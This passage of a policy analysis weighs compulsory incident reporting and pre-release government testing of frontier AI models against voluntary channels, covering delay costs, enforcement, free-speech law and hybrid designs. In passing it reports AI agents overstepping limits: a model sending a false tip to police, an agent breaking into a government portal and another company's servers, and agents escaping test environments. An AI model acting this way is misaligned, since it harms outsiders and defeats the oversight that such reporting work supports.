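Part of the developer's loss may also be a competitor's gain. If customers switch to an equally good rival for a month, the developer loses sales but the economy loses little. A review that delays every developer equally causes less switching, but customers have to wait for better models. They lose most when the new model would have helped them find weaknesses in their computer systems, or when it is safer than the one it replaces.

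A developer can avoid some of the delay by giving the government access while its own final tests are still running, but officials may then examine a version that differs from the one customers get. Sexton recommends releasing models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, which would let the people with the most urgent need start early.

Delays could add up if every substantial change to a model triggered a new review. A developer that made four such changes a year would have versions waiting for a total of 120 to 240 days. Sexton notes that developers release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. The bill's 60-day limit prevents any single review from taking that long.

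Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the test might prevent. Suppose a 30-day review costs $82 million in lost profit and $1 million for the testers. The review breaks even if it has an 8.3% chance of preventing a $1 billion accident. For a $50 billion accident, a chance of about 0.17% is enough. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, so people who agree about the cost of the delay can still disagree about whether the review is worthwhile.

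### Small firms and revenue thresholds

Paperwork is a greater burden for small companies because much of it costs the same whatever the company's size. Suppose the full set of duties costs $5 million a year. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on these duties, one with $500 million would spend 1%, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%.

California responded by raising the revenue threshold for its heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million shortly before it passed SB 53. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish a simpler document about each model, but they don't have to write a safety framework.

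The three lobby groups also objected to the threshold because a small company can build a powerful model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek and quoted the governor's own expert group, which had advised against thresholds based on the usual measures of company size. The point is sound, although the groups' members include large companies that would prefer their smaller rivals to carry the same burden. In the five-developer example, exempting a small developer is sensible if its reports would be worth little, but a mistake if its model is as dangerous as anyone else's, because its report would then bring the group the same 30.

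Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars, so even a relatively small company that does it can presumably afford someone to fill in an incident form. Independent testing costs more, but a government could pay for the first test of a small developer's model instead of exempting it.

A threshold can also discourage growth. If crossing it costs $5 million a year and a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, the company needs another $25 million in revenue to recover that cost. A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to stay below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold for that reason, and it couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting up, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

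### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can weaken the motives that made people behave well without one. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The four centres without a fine saw no such change.

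Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see the fine as the price of extra childcare. Economists call this crowding out. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels, and a much larger fine would presumably have made parents punctual.

Crowding out could happen with incident reports. A developer that reports voluntarily can present itself as responsible, but it gets no credit for reports the law requires. Suppose, as before, that the five developers have private gains from reporting of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and that only those with more than 4 report. The table leaves out these gains and the cost of enforcement.

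| Rule | Developers that report | Gain to the group |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | 2 | 40 |
| Expected fine of 2, private gains unchanged | 3 | 60 |
| Expected fine of 2, private gains wiped out | 0 | 0 |
| Expected fine above 4 | 5 | 100 |

A weak fine helps a little if developers keep their other reasons to report, but it is worse than no law if it removes those reasons. A fine large enough to work by itself gets all five developers to report whether or not those other reasons remain. If the Haifa result applies to AI developers, a government couldn't undo the damage by repealing a weak duty.

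A study of ten day-care centres is weak evidence about AI companies. Parents felt guilty towards a teacher they knew, while a company may report mainly to please customers and officials. Those customers and officials might think worse of a company that breaks the law than of one that keeps quiet, so a legal duty could increase what the company gains from reporting. The danger seems greatest for reports that nobody outside the company expects, such as Anthropic's message to the Philadelphia police, where conscience may have mattered more than reputation.

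### A duty that hardly anyone enforces

New York City has already tried requiring AI disclosures with very little enforcement. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to publish an independent bias audit of certain automated tools they use to choose whom to hire or promote. For a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

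The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the rule. In 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

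Frontier developers are fewer and easier to watch than New York's employers, but they would also decide for themselves whether an event met the definition of an incident. If a regulator never checks those decisions, it still has to pay its staff and honest companies still pay lawyers to help them comply, while the companies that most needed compelling carry on as before.

Spending too little on enforcement can be worse than spending nothing. If two of the five developers would report voluntarily, their reports add 40 in value. An enforcement office that costs 15 and changes nobody's behaviour reduces the net gain to 25. An office that costs 30 and gets all five to report raises the net gain to 70, provided the reports keep their full value.

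California may be at risk of enforcing SB 53 too weakly. Before passing the bill, the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Department of Justice had warned in August that it would need extra money to carry out the earlier version.

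## What justifies compelling developers, and what speaks against it?

Compulsion is justified mainly because a frontier model can harm people who never agreed to the risk and who may not learn of it unless the developer tells them. That is probably enough to justify a duty to report severe incidents. A duty to submit models for testing needs more justification, because it takes developers' time and exposes their secrets. A power to forbid a release needs the most, because it relies on immature tests and on officials who might misuse it.

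### People who never agreed to the risk

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that the public currently depends on the discretion of a few executives. She cites Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. The decision may have been responsible, but she objects to a safety regime that depends on which CEO is in charge.

Consent usually makes a private arrangement acceptable. A developer and a testing body can settle terms between themselves if nobody else bears the consequences. Services Australia, however, had to take its portal offline even though it had no such arrangement with OpenAI.

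Sexton points out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, but the rules differ by product. A new medicine needs the government's approval, while American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards and the regulator checks some of them afterwards. These precedents support some form of compulsion, but not necessarily a requirement for government approval before release.

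An opponent could reply that people bear many risks they never agreed to, such as being hit by a lorry, and that the courts can make whoever causes harm pay for it. Compensation through the courts may be enough for ordinary damage, but not for harm that victims can't trace to its source or that the developer can't pay for.

### Facts that only the developer has

The US government typically learns about AI failures from the press, according to Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), she called for mandatory reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, similarly said that when a company hides a data breach,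 the hackers know about it but its customers don't.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that broad mandates are cumbersome, can produce information of little use, and may lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie answered that a company could use its participation to show a court that it had acted reasonably. This only partly meets the objection, because a company that does not report incidents may never be sued. Thierer was still open to reporting, and suggested focusing on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which is close to Jeanmarie's list.

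Representative Gottheimer applies the argument to testing. He contended on 17 November that voluntary tests cannot substitute for national security oversight, according to MeriTalk. Until someone tests a new model, even its developer may not know what it can do. That is a good reason to test it, but it doesn't show that the government must do the testing. The stronger reasons for compulsion are that some developers decline and that, as Sexton points out, those now cooperating can stop at any time.

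### The same rule for every competitor

Some developers have asked for binding rules themselves. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and he asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. He also wanted developers to have to notify an organisation promptly in writing if their models circumvent its security controls during development or evaluation and materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information.

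OpenAI did not email Services Australia about the Medicare break-in until the next day. A company can evidently favour a rule without acting on it while it is optional, as one would expect from the five-developer example. Lehane's proposed rule would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model only filled in a public form.

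Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, even the most responsible company gets blamed for harm done by the least responsible. But reports won't help customers tell the two apart if the state keeps them confidential, as California and New York do.

Developers that ask for regulation invite suspicion about their motives. When OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that such rules could protect the company from competitors. Lehane responds that the requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to startups. That would spare small firms, but it would not help the smallest of those laboratories compete with the largest.

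OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stronger CAISI and a federal framework that builds on the state laws. In a critique of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes that CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a kind that rarely constrains it.

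### The speed of Washington

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation warned in May that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

The Trump administration gives much the same reason for refusing mandatory preclearance. In the executive order published on 2 June, the president credited America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also wanted the best and most secure technology deployed rapidly against threats. Even voluntary review had raised concerns in May, when the White House postponed a signing ceremony over fears for American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

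Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government forced Anthropic to suspend its best models. The administration's stated reason therefore seems to count against a standing review of every model, but not against stopping a particular one.

A review can be quick. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said it should take "a few days or a few weeks" and warned that a bloated bureaucracy would hurt America's chances in the AI race. The first 30 days under Gottheimer's bill might just fit that timeline, but the 30-day extension probably wouldn't. Carvao accepts narrow, fast testing by experts but fears it could gradually become a licensing regime unless the law limits its scope and duration.

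Castro's objection hardly applies to incident reporting, because a developer need not delay a model's release to report a past break-in to the government.

### Tests that may not be ready

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), or even AI assistance with cyberattacks and weapons. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. The blueprint also attaches duties and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term.

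False alarms matter more when the consequences of being flagged are more serious. Suppose a government tests 30 models a year, one of which is dangerous. The test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. On average, it flags 0.9 dangerous models and 2.9 safe ones a year, so about three-quarters of the flagged models are safe. These false alarms are a nuisance if a flag leads only to a second round of tests, but if a flag blocks release, they keep safe models off the market.

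Even that might be worthwhile if the dangerous model could kill thousands of people. Without the test, someone would still have to decide whether to release the model, with even less evidence. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is an assessment rather than a scientific fact, and he wants monitoring to continue after release. The weakness of the tests is a better reason to avoid automatic penalties than to avoid testing.

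Reporting duties have a milder version of the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the blueprint's "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had no settled definition of what companies must report.

### Compelled speech

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so an American court may strike it down under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply:

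- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech. Under the Central Hudson case of 1980, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer review*, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It permits compelled statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and the burden is not undue.

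Courts used to apply the lenient standard to most facts that businesses had to disclose. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that required disclosures from crisis pregnancy centres, reasoning that abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since argued, with some success, that scientific disputes count as controversies too.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has decided several cases that are relevant to AI. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) summarises the newest, a 2–1 ruling of 9 November on the state's climate disclosure laws.

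| Required disclosure | Year | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that a phone carried in a pocket may exceed radiation guidelines | 2019 | Upheld | Factual, and takes no side in a heated political controversy |
| Social media companies' reports on moderating topics such as hate speech | 2024 | Blocked | Politically fraught topics |
| Online services' reports on risks to children | 2024 | Blocked | Makes companies give opinions on harmful content |
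| A company's own greenhouse gas emissions | 2026 | Allowed for now | Facts about its own operations |
| Emissions of its suppliers and customers | 2026 | Probably unconstitutional | Concerns independent third parties |
| Its climate-related financial risks | 2026 | Probably unconstitutional | Subjective predictions on a contested issue |

By this reasoning, a duty to report the date and facts of an AI incident looks fairly safe, because it resembles a company's report of its own emissions. SB 53 also requires summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, which look more like the climate-risk reports. Even reporting an incident can require this kind of judgement, because under SB 53's definition a developer must decide whether a model's deception has materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A duty to report what customers do with a model might resemble the duty to report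 suppliers' and customers' emissions.

Keeping reports confidential may not solve the problem. The court applied the First Amendment to the reports on risks to children even though they would have gone to the state in confidence. The line between facts and judgements is also unsettled. The dissenting judge in the climate case would have blocked even the reports on a company's own emissions, because facts don't, in that judge's view, become commercial speech just because investors find them useful (National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, 2026). New York is under a different appeals court, which doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

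The most direct test so far is xAI's lawsuit to stop AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law, but he applied intermediate scrutiny and cautioned that xAI might still win. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

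#### Trade secrets

xAI also argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had not shown that its data or methods were more sensitive than its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*.

The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in 1984, when the chemical company Monsanto challenged a law that let the government disclose and use its pesticide data. The court held that a company has no claim if it submits data knowing that the government may disclose it, but that it may have one if the government promised confidentiality. A government that promises to keep AI test results secret should therefore expect courts to hold it to that promise.

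This objection is stronger against testing than against reporting. A developer can describe an incident without revealing how it built the model, but evaluators may need a version of the model without safeguards. Under S. 5061, the NSA would receive the weights themselves, which are probably the company's most valuable secret.

### Who controls the power to block

Sexton argues that a published rule would constrain officials as well as developers. He writes that the June directive against Anthropic followed a warning from another company, not a systematic evaluation, and that the officials who received the warning had taken no part in the earlier tests. In his view, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government treated it very differently. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Department of War. When the government lifted the restrictions, it did not explain why the model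 was now safe. Sexton objects that outsiders can't tell whether politics decided the matter, and he doesn't claim to know himself.

One objection is that a statute could give officials more power to misuse. Sexton acknowledges that this administration or a later one could use control over releases for reasons other than safety. Officials could also approve a friendly company's model too easily. Critics of the US testing centre's informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

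Sexton replies that the government already has a veto in practice, so the choice is whether that veto has rules. But a new statute would leave the existing veto in place unless Congress also limited the use of export controls. Without that limit, a developer could pass every required test and still receive a letter like Anthropic's.

He suggests that any decision to block a model should expire after a set time and be as easy to reverse as possible. Private auditors licensed by the government might be harder for a president to influence, but the developers would pay them, and they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. A right to challenge a block in court, which the Senate negotiators have discussed, would help only if the court acted within weeks.

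### How much each power has to justify

Filing a report takes a developer some work and causes some embarrassment, and an unnecessary report wastes a few hours. Castro's worry about speed, the weakness of the tests and the fear of a political veto are therefore poor reasons to oppose a reporting duty. The better objections concern lawsuits and vague definitions. Listing specific events, such as stolen weights or a break-in at another organisation, would make the definitions less vague and the duty easier to defend as a requirement to disclose facts.

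Supporters of mandatory testing have to show that outsiders would learn something important that a developer would not find or share on its own. Mandatory testing can be justified before the tests are good enough to support a pass mark, as long as a bad result doesn't automatically stop the release. The government would also have to protect the information it sees and keep to a deadline.

A government that forbids a release needs good evidence that the harm would be very grave and that it could not simply withdraw the model later. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, nevertheless wants mandatory incident reports and a power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

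The moral case for such a power is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall their weights, but the legal case may be weakest there. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint (a ban on speech before it takes place). The court later withdrew that opinion, and model weights may deserve less protection than code because hardly anyone can read them. Lehane wants frontier safety rules that don't become "open-weights policy by another name". But a rule probably could not stop the most dangerous irreversible releases without restricting at least some open models.

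## How can compulsory and voluntary channels be combined?

A combined system would require developers to report a short list of serious events, let them report everything else through a protected channel, and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment. Most proposals for AI follow roughly this plan. They differ mainly on whether near misses belong on the compulsory list and on who should investigate.

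CSET proposed a hybrid reporting system in 2024. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, and individuals and groups could report others voluntarily. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. One federal authority would set minimum requirements, which other bodies could adapt to their fields. In 2025, CSET listed what a report should contain, including the type of incident, the severity of harm, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. It intended the list for compulsory reports but wanted the other channels to use it too, which would make their reports easier to compare.

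The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that advised the state's governor, proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. GovAI's brief, published after the attack on Hugging Face, proposed extending developers' duty to report to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

Wei and Heim describe seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They don't recommend a single design. The goal affects most of the other choices, and a government that wants both accountability and candid reports it can learn from may need two systems.

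### Which events should be compulsory?

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) disagrees with GovAI, arguing that voluntary channels usually suit near misses better and that an overly broad reporting duty could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum's members would be subject to a wider duty, which gives them a reason to oppose it, but the number of reports could still be a problem. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, ten harmful AI incidents a year would come with up to 3,000 near misses, more than a small office could investigate.

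One compromise is to require developers to report individually only the near misses that are easy to recognise, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and to report quarterly totals for the rest. Turning those totals into rates would require a measure of how much developers use their agents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, calculated rates of self-driving incidents using California's records of autonomous miles driven. For AI agents, the equivalent might be the number of runs with internet access. Developers could use the voluntary channel to explain the near misses they learned most from.

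The wording of the duty also matters. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that some state definitions require facts that only an investigation could establish, such as whether a model's deception increased catastrophic risk. They would base reporting on whether an event reveals something important, such as an unexpected capability or a failed safeguard. That test suits a brief report but is a poor basis for a fine, because a company can always say it expected what happened. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules on disclosing defects. One manufacturer denied that a problem concerned safety and later recalled cars because of it.

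Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a fully compulsory system that links reporting to testing. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help a non-expert exploit software flaws, it would have to report any case of a non-expert doing so with the model's help, even if no damage resulted.

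The definition would adapt to each new model. But a developer that claimed less would have less to report, so someone would have to set minimum claims. The proposal also covers only publicly deployed models, so it would have missed most of the 2026 incidents.

Little evidence shows which definition works best. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that no previous work had evaluated whether such criteria work reliably on real AI incidents. Legislators could at least check which of the 2026 incidents a draft law would have covered.

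### Who should receive and see reports?

The people affected by an incident need to know enough to protect themselves. Other developers need to know why it happened, while a prosecutor wants to know who ignored a warning. A single report for all of them would probably reach the victims too late and disclose too little to the other developers.

Wei and Heim find that regulators usually run compulsory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run systems meant for learning. Companies may trust an agency that can't punish them, and regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and other events and passes them to the right agency, so companies don't have to choose between offices. In American cybersecurity, by contrast, at least 45 reporting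 requirements are spread across 22 federal agencies.

CAISI could run the voluntary channel for AI, since it knows the models and has no power to punish developers. But the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, below Sexton's figure of $15 million. CAISI's staff also report informally to the White House, which might make companies doubt that a candid account would stay confidential.

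CSET wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for American aviation and has no regulatory authority. Ortega would instead let one government agency both investigate an incident and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. This could get a fix to every relevant developer quickly, but a developer would know that its report might lead to new obligations.

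Confidentiality can also vary by recipient, which Kolt and colleagues call differential disclosure. A trusted investigator might see the full record of the model's actions, while competitors got a description of the flaw and the public a summary. An opinion piece in Independent Australia warns that a public register that revealed nothing meaningful would become a public-relations exercise. A useful entry could give the type of incident, when it happened, when the developer found it, when those affected were told, and whether the developer had fixed the cause. This would reveal slow detection without exposing trade secrets or personal data.

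Confidentiality rules can also keep reports from officials who need them. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict the sharing of developers' assessments of internal models, even though the federal government is better placed to act on national security risks. They suggest exchanging information with allies too, which the EU's AI Act allows under confidentiality agreements.

### How far should a court be able to use a report?

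Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept their reports out of litigation.

A law could bar a victim's lawyer from using a company's incident report as evidence but still let the lawyer demand the original logs and question the engineers about what happened. The victim would keep most of the evidence, and the company would have less reason to avoid a frank analysis in its report. The law would also have to require companies to keep the logs, and GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve.

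GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours. A pilot could waive regulatory fines for prompt and complete reports, but not for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. Victims could still claim compensation, so companies would still have a reason to prevent incidents, but they would also still have some fear of reporting them.

It is unclear whom the Trump administration wants to protect. Bloomberg's account of the task force's November meeting, relayed by Shorouk News, concerns limiting AI companies' liability. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, citing an administration spokesperson, instead describes protection for critical infrastructure providers that disclose vulnerabilities and attacks. Protecting a bank that reports an attack could help the government hear from victims but wouldn't encourage an AI developer to report its own agent.

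Companies may also need protection when they share information with each other, since competition law can make rivals wary of doing so. A 2015 law protects some exchanges of cybersecurity information, but Reuters reported in November that the law was due to expire in December.

### Punishing concealment

A mixed system can build on the reduced fine for self-reporting. It would impose little or no penalty when a company reports an incident on time, and a much larger one when the company hides it. The company should still pay for repairs and for harm to others.

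Even a well-designed penalty needs a clear deadline and an authority to enforce it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites Europe's data-protection law, which has a 72-hour deadline, a named supervisory authority and fines for failing to notify. Of the paper's 105 findings on serious AI incident reporting, 78 were that no rule existed, and the other 27 included recommendations as well as duties.

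A government can't easily punish concealment if it must prove that someone at the company knew about the incident. It can more easily check whether the company kept its logs, ran the required searches and sent staff warnings to the right person. A law could penalise a company for failing to do these things, even without proof of a cover-up. It should also penalise false or misleading reports, so that a company can't gain protection by reporting only the harmless part of an incident.

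### Checking for missing reports

Logs need to show what an agent did and which company was responsible for it, so GovAI asks for more reliable agent attribution. If agents carried an identifier that outsiders could trace, a website owner would know whom to contact about suspicious activity. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems for AI agents may not record enough to reconstruct an incident, and that keeping user data raises privacy concerns. More monitoring also produces more alerts for people to check.

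Random audits are unlikely to find rare incidents. If one of 481 million transcripts contained an incident, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 48,000 chance of finding it. Auditors would do better to search for outgoing emails, submitted forms and access to other companies' servers.

An auditor could also plant simulated incidents to measure how many a developer detects. In the earlier example, two companies had 100 incidents each, but one detected 60 and the other 10. If they caught 60% and 10% of the planted incidents, the auditor could estimate that each had about 100 real ones. This works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to detect as real ones and the companies can't tell which are planted.

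Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a company has found but not reported. California's protection covers employees whose job involves critical safety risks, but a network engineer or contractor may be the first to notice an AI agent contacting strangers. Protecting anyone who reports such an incident in good faith would make these incidents harder to conceal.

The public can report incidents that nobody inside the company noticed. Wei and Heim find that not all developers have a way for outsiders to report harm, and that existing forms don't always ask what happened. Public databases offer another check, but they are slow. In Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving vehicles, reports took an average of 170 days to appear.

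### Designing a testing duty

A testing duty can start with a computing threshold, which officials can check before anyone knows what a model can do. A short screening test could then identify which models need a full review. The duty should include powerful internal models, since many of the 2026 incidents happened before release. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the federal practices call for a structured risk assessment before developers start a training run, an evaluation or a deployment.

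Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on internal models, partly because METR has argued that such reports reduce the temptation to rush assessments before a launch. They also want minimum requirements, so that companies can't avoid a reporting duty by skipping or weakening their risk assessments. The law could require a core set of tests and let developers submit further results in confidence. It shouldn't punish a developer for discovering a danger in an optional test, but the developer should lose that protection if it releases the model without dealing with the danger.

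Government experts are best placed to run tests that need classified information, while independent evaluators could look for deception or escape attempts by models. The law could let a public body assign the evaluators so that developers can't pick lenient ones. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested instead that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The California report recommended legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, which would encourage voluntary testing alongside official testing.

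After a bad result, the developer could first get time to repair the model before a second test. If the problem remained, the government could limit the release to certain users or seek a temporary order to delay it, and reserve an outright block for the most serious cases.

Reviews also need a deadline that the testers can meet. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and the government has two teams that each take 30 days per model. The teams can review about 24 of the 30 models. If developers may release a model once its review deadline has passed, about six models a year will be released without a review. If developers must wait for the review, the two teams will need another 90 days to clear the six models left at the end of the year.

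A screening test would reduce the number of full reviews, but some might still be late. In that case, a developer could release a closed model to a limited group of customers while testing continued, because it could withdraw the model later. A model with downloadable weights could wait for one fixed extension, after which the government would need a court order to delay it further. The review period should begin only when the testers have the access they need, or a developer could use up the review period by withholding access.

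### The Philadelphia tip under three regimes

The comparison below illustrates how these choices could work together, using the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police. Only the voluntary column uses the actual dates. The punitive law fines the developer for the incident, requires a report within 72 hours of discovery and allows anyone to use the report in court. The mixed law has the same deadline, but if the developer meets it, the law waives the fine and limits the use of the report in court. It also requires a search every 30 days for messages and forms that models have sent to outsiders.

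| | Purely voluntary | Purely punitive | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the developer find the tip? | 28 September | 28 September, or never if it avoids searching | By 17 August, if the search works |
| When do the police hear? | 7 October | By 1 October, or never | By 20 August |
| Who else hears? | The public, on 9 October | The regulator, by 1 October, or nobody | A reporting office, by 20 August; other developers later, without the company's name |
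| What does the report contain? | Whatever the company chooses | The required facts, after lawyers have reviewed them | A short notice, then a full account by 19 September |
| What does the developer face? | Criticism | A fine, and perhaps a lawsuit | No fine if it reports on time, but a large one for concealment |

In this illustration, the police would get a warning 48 days earlier under the mixed regime than they did from Anthropic. The reporting deadline alone would account for only six of those days, and the other 42 would come from the search. The gain from the search depends on what the law requires companies to look for.

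The definition of an incident could also exclude relevant cases. The federal practices give unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, but only if nobody instructed the agent to do it. Anthropic's exercise asked the model to invent tasks for web pages and then perform them, so a company could argue that the model had followed instructions. A duty to report any false submission to a public authority would avoid that argument.
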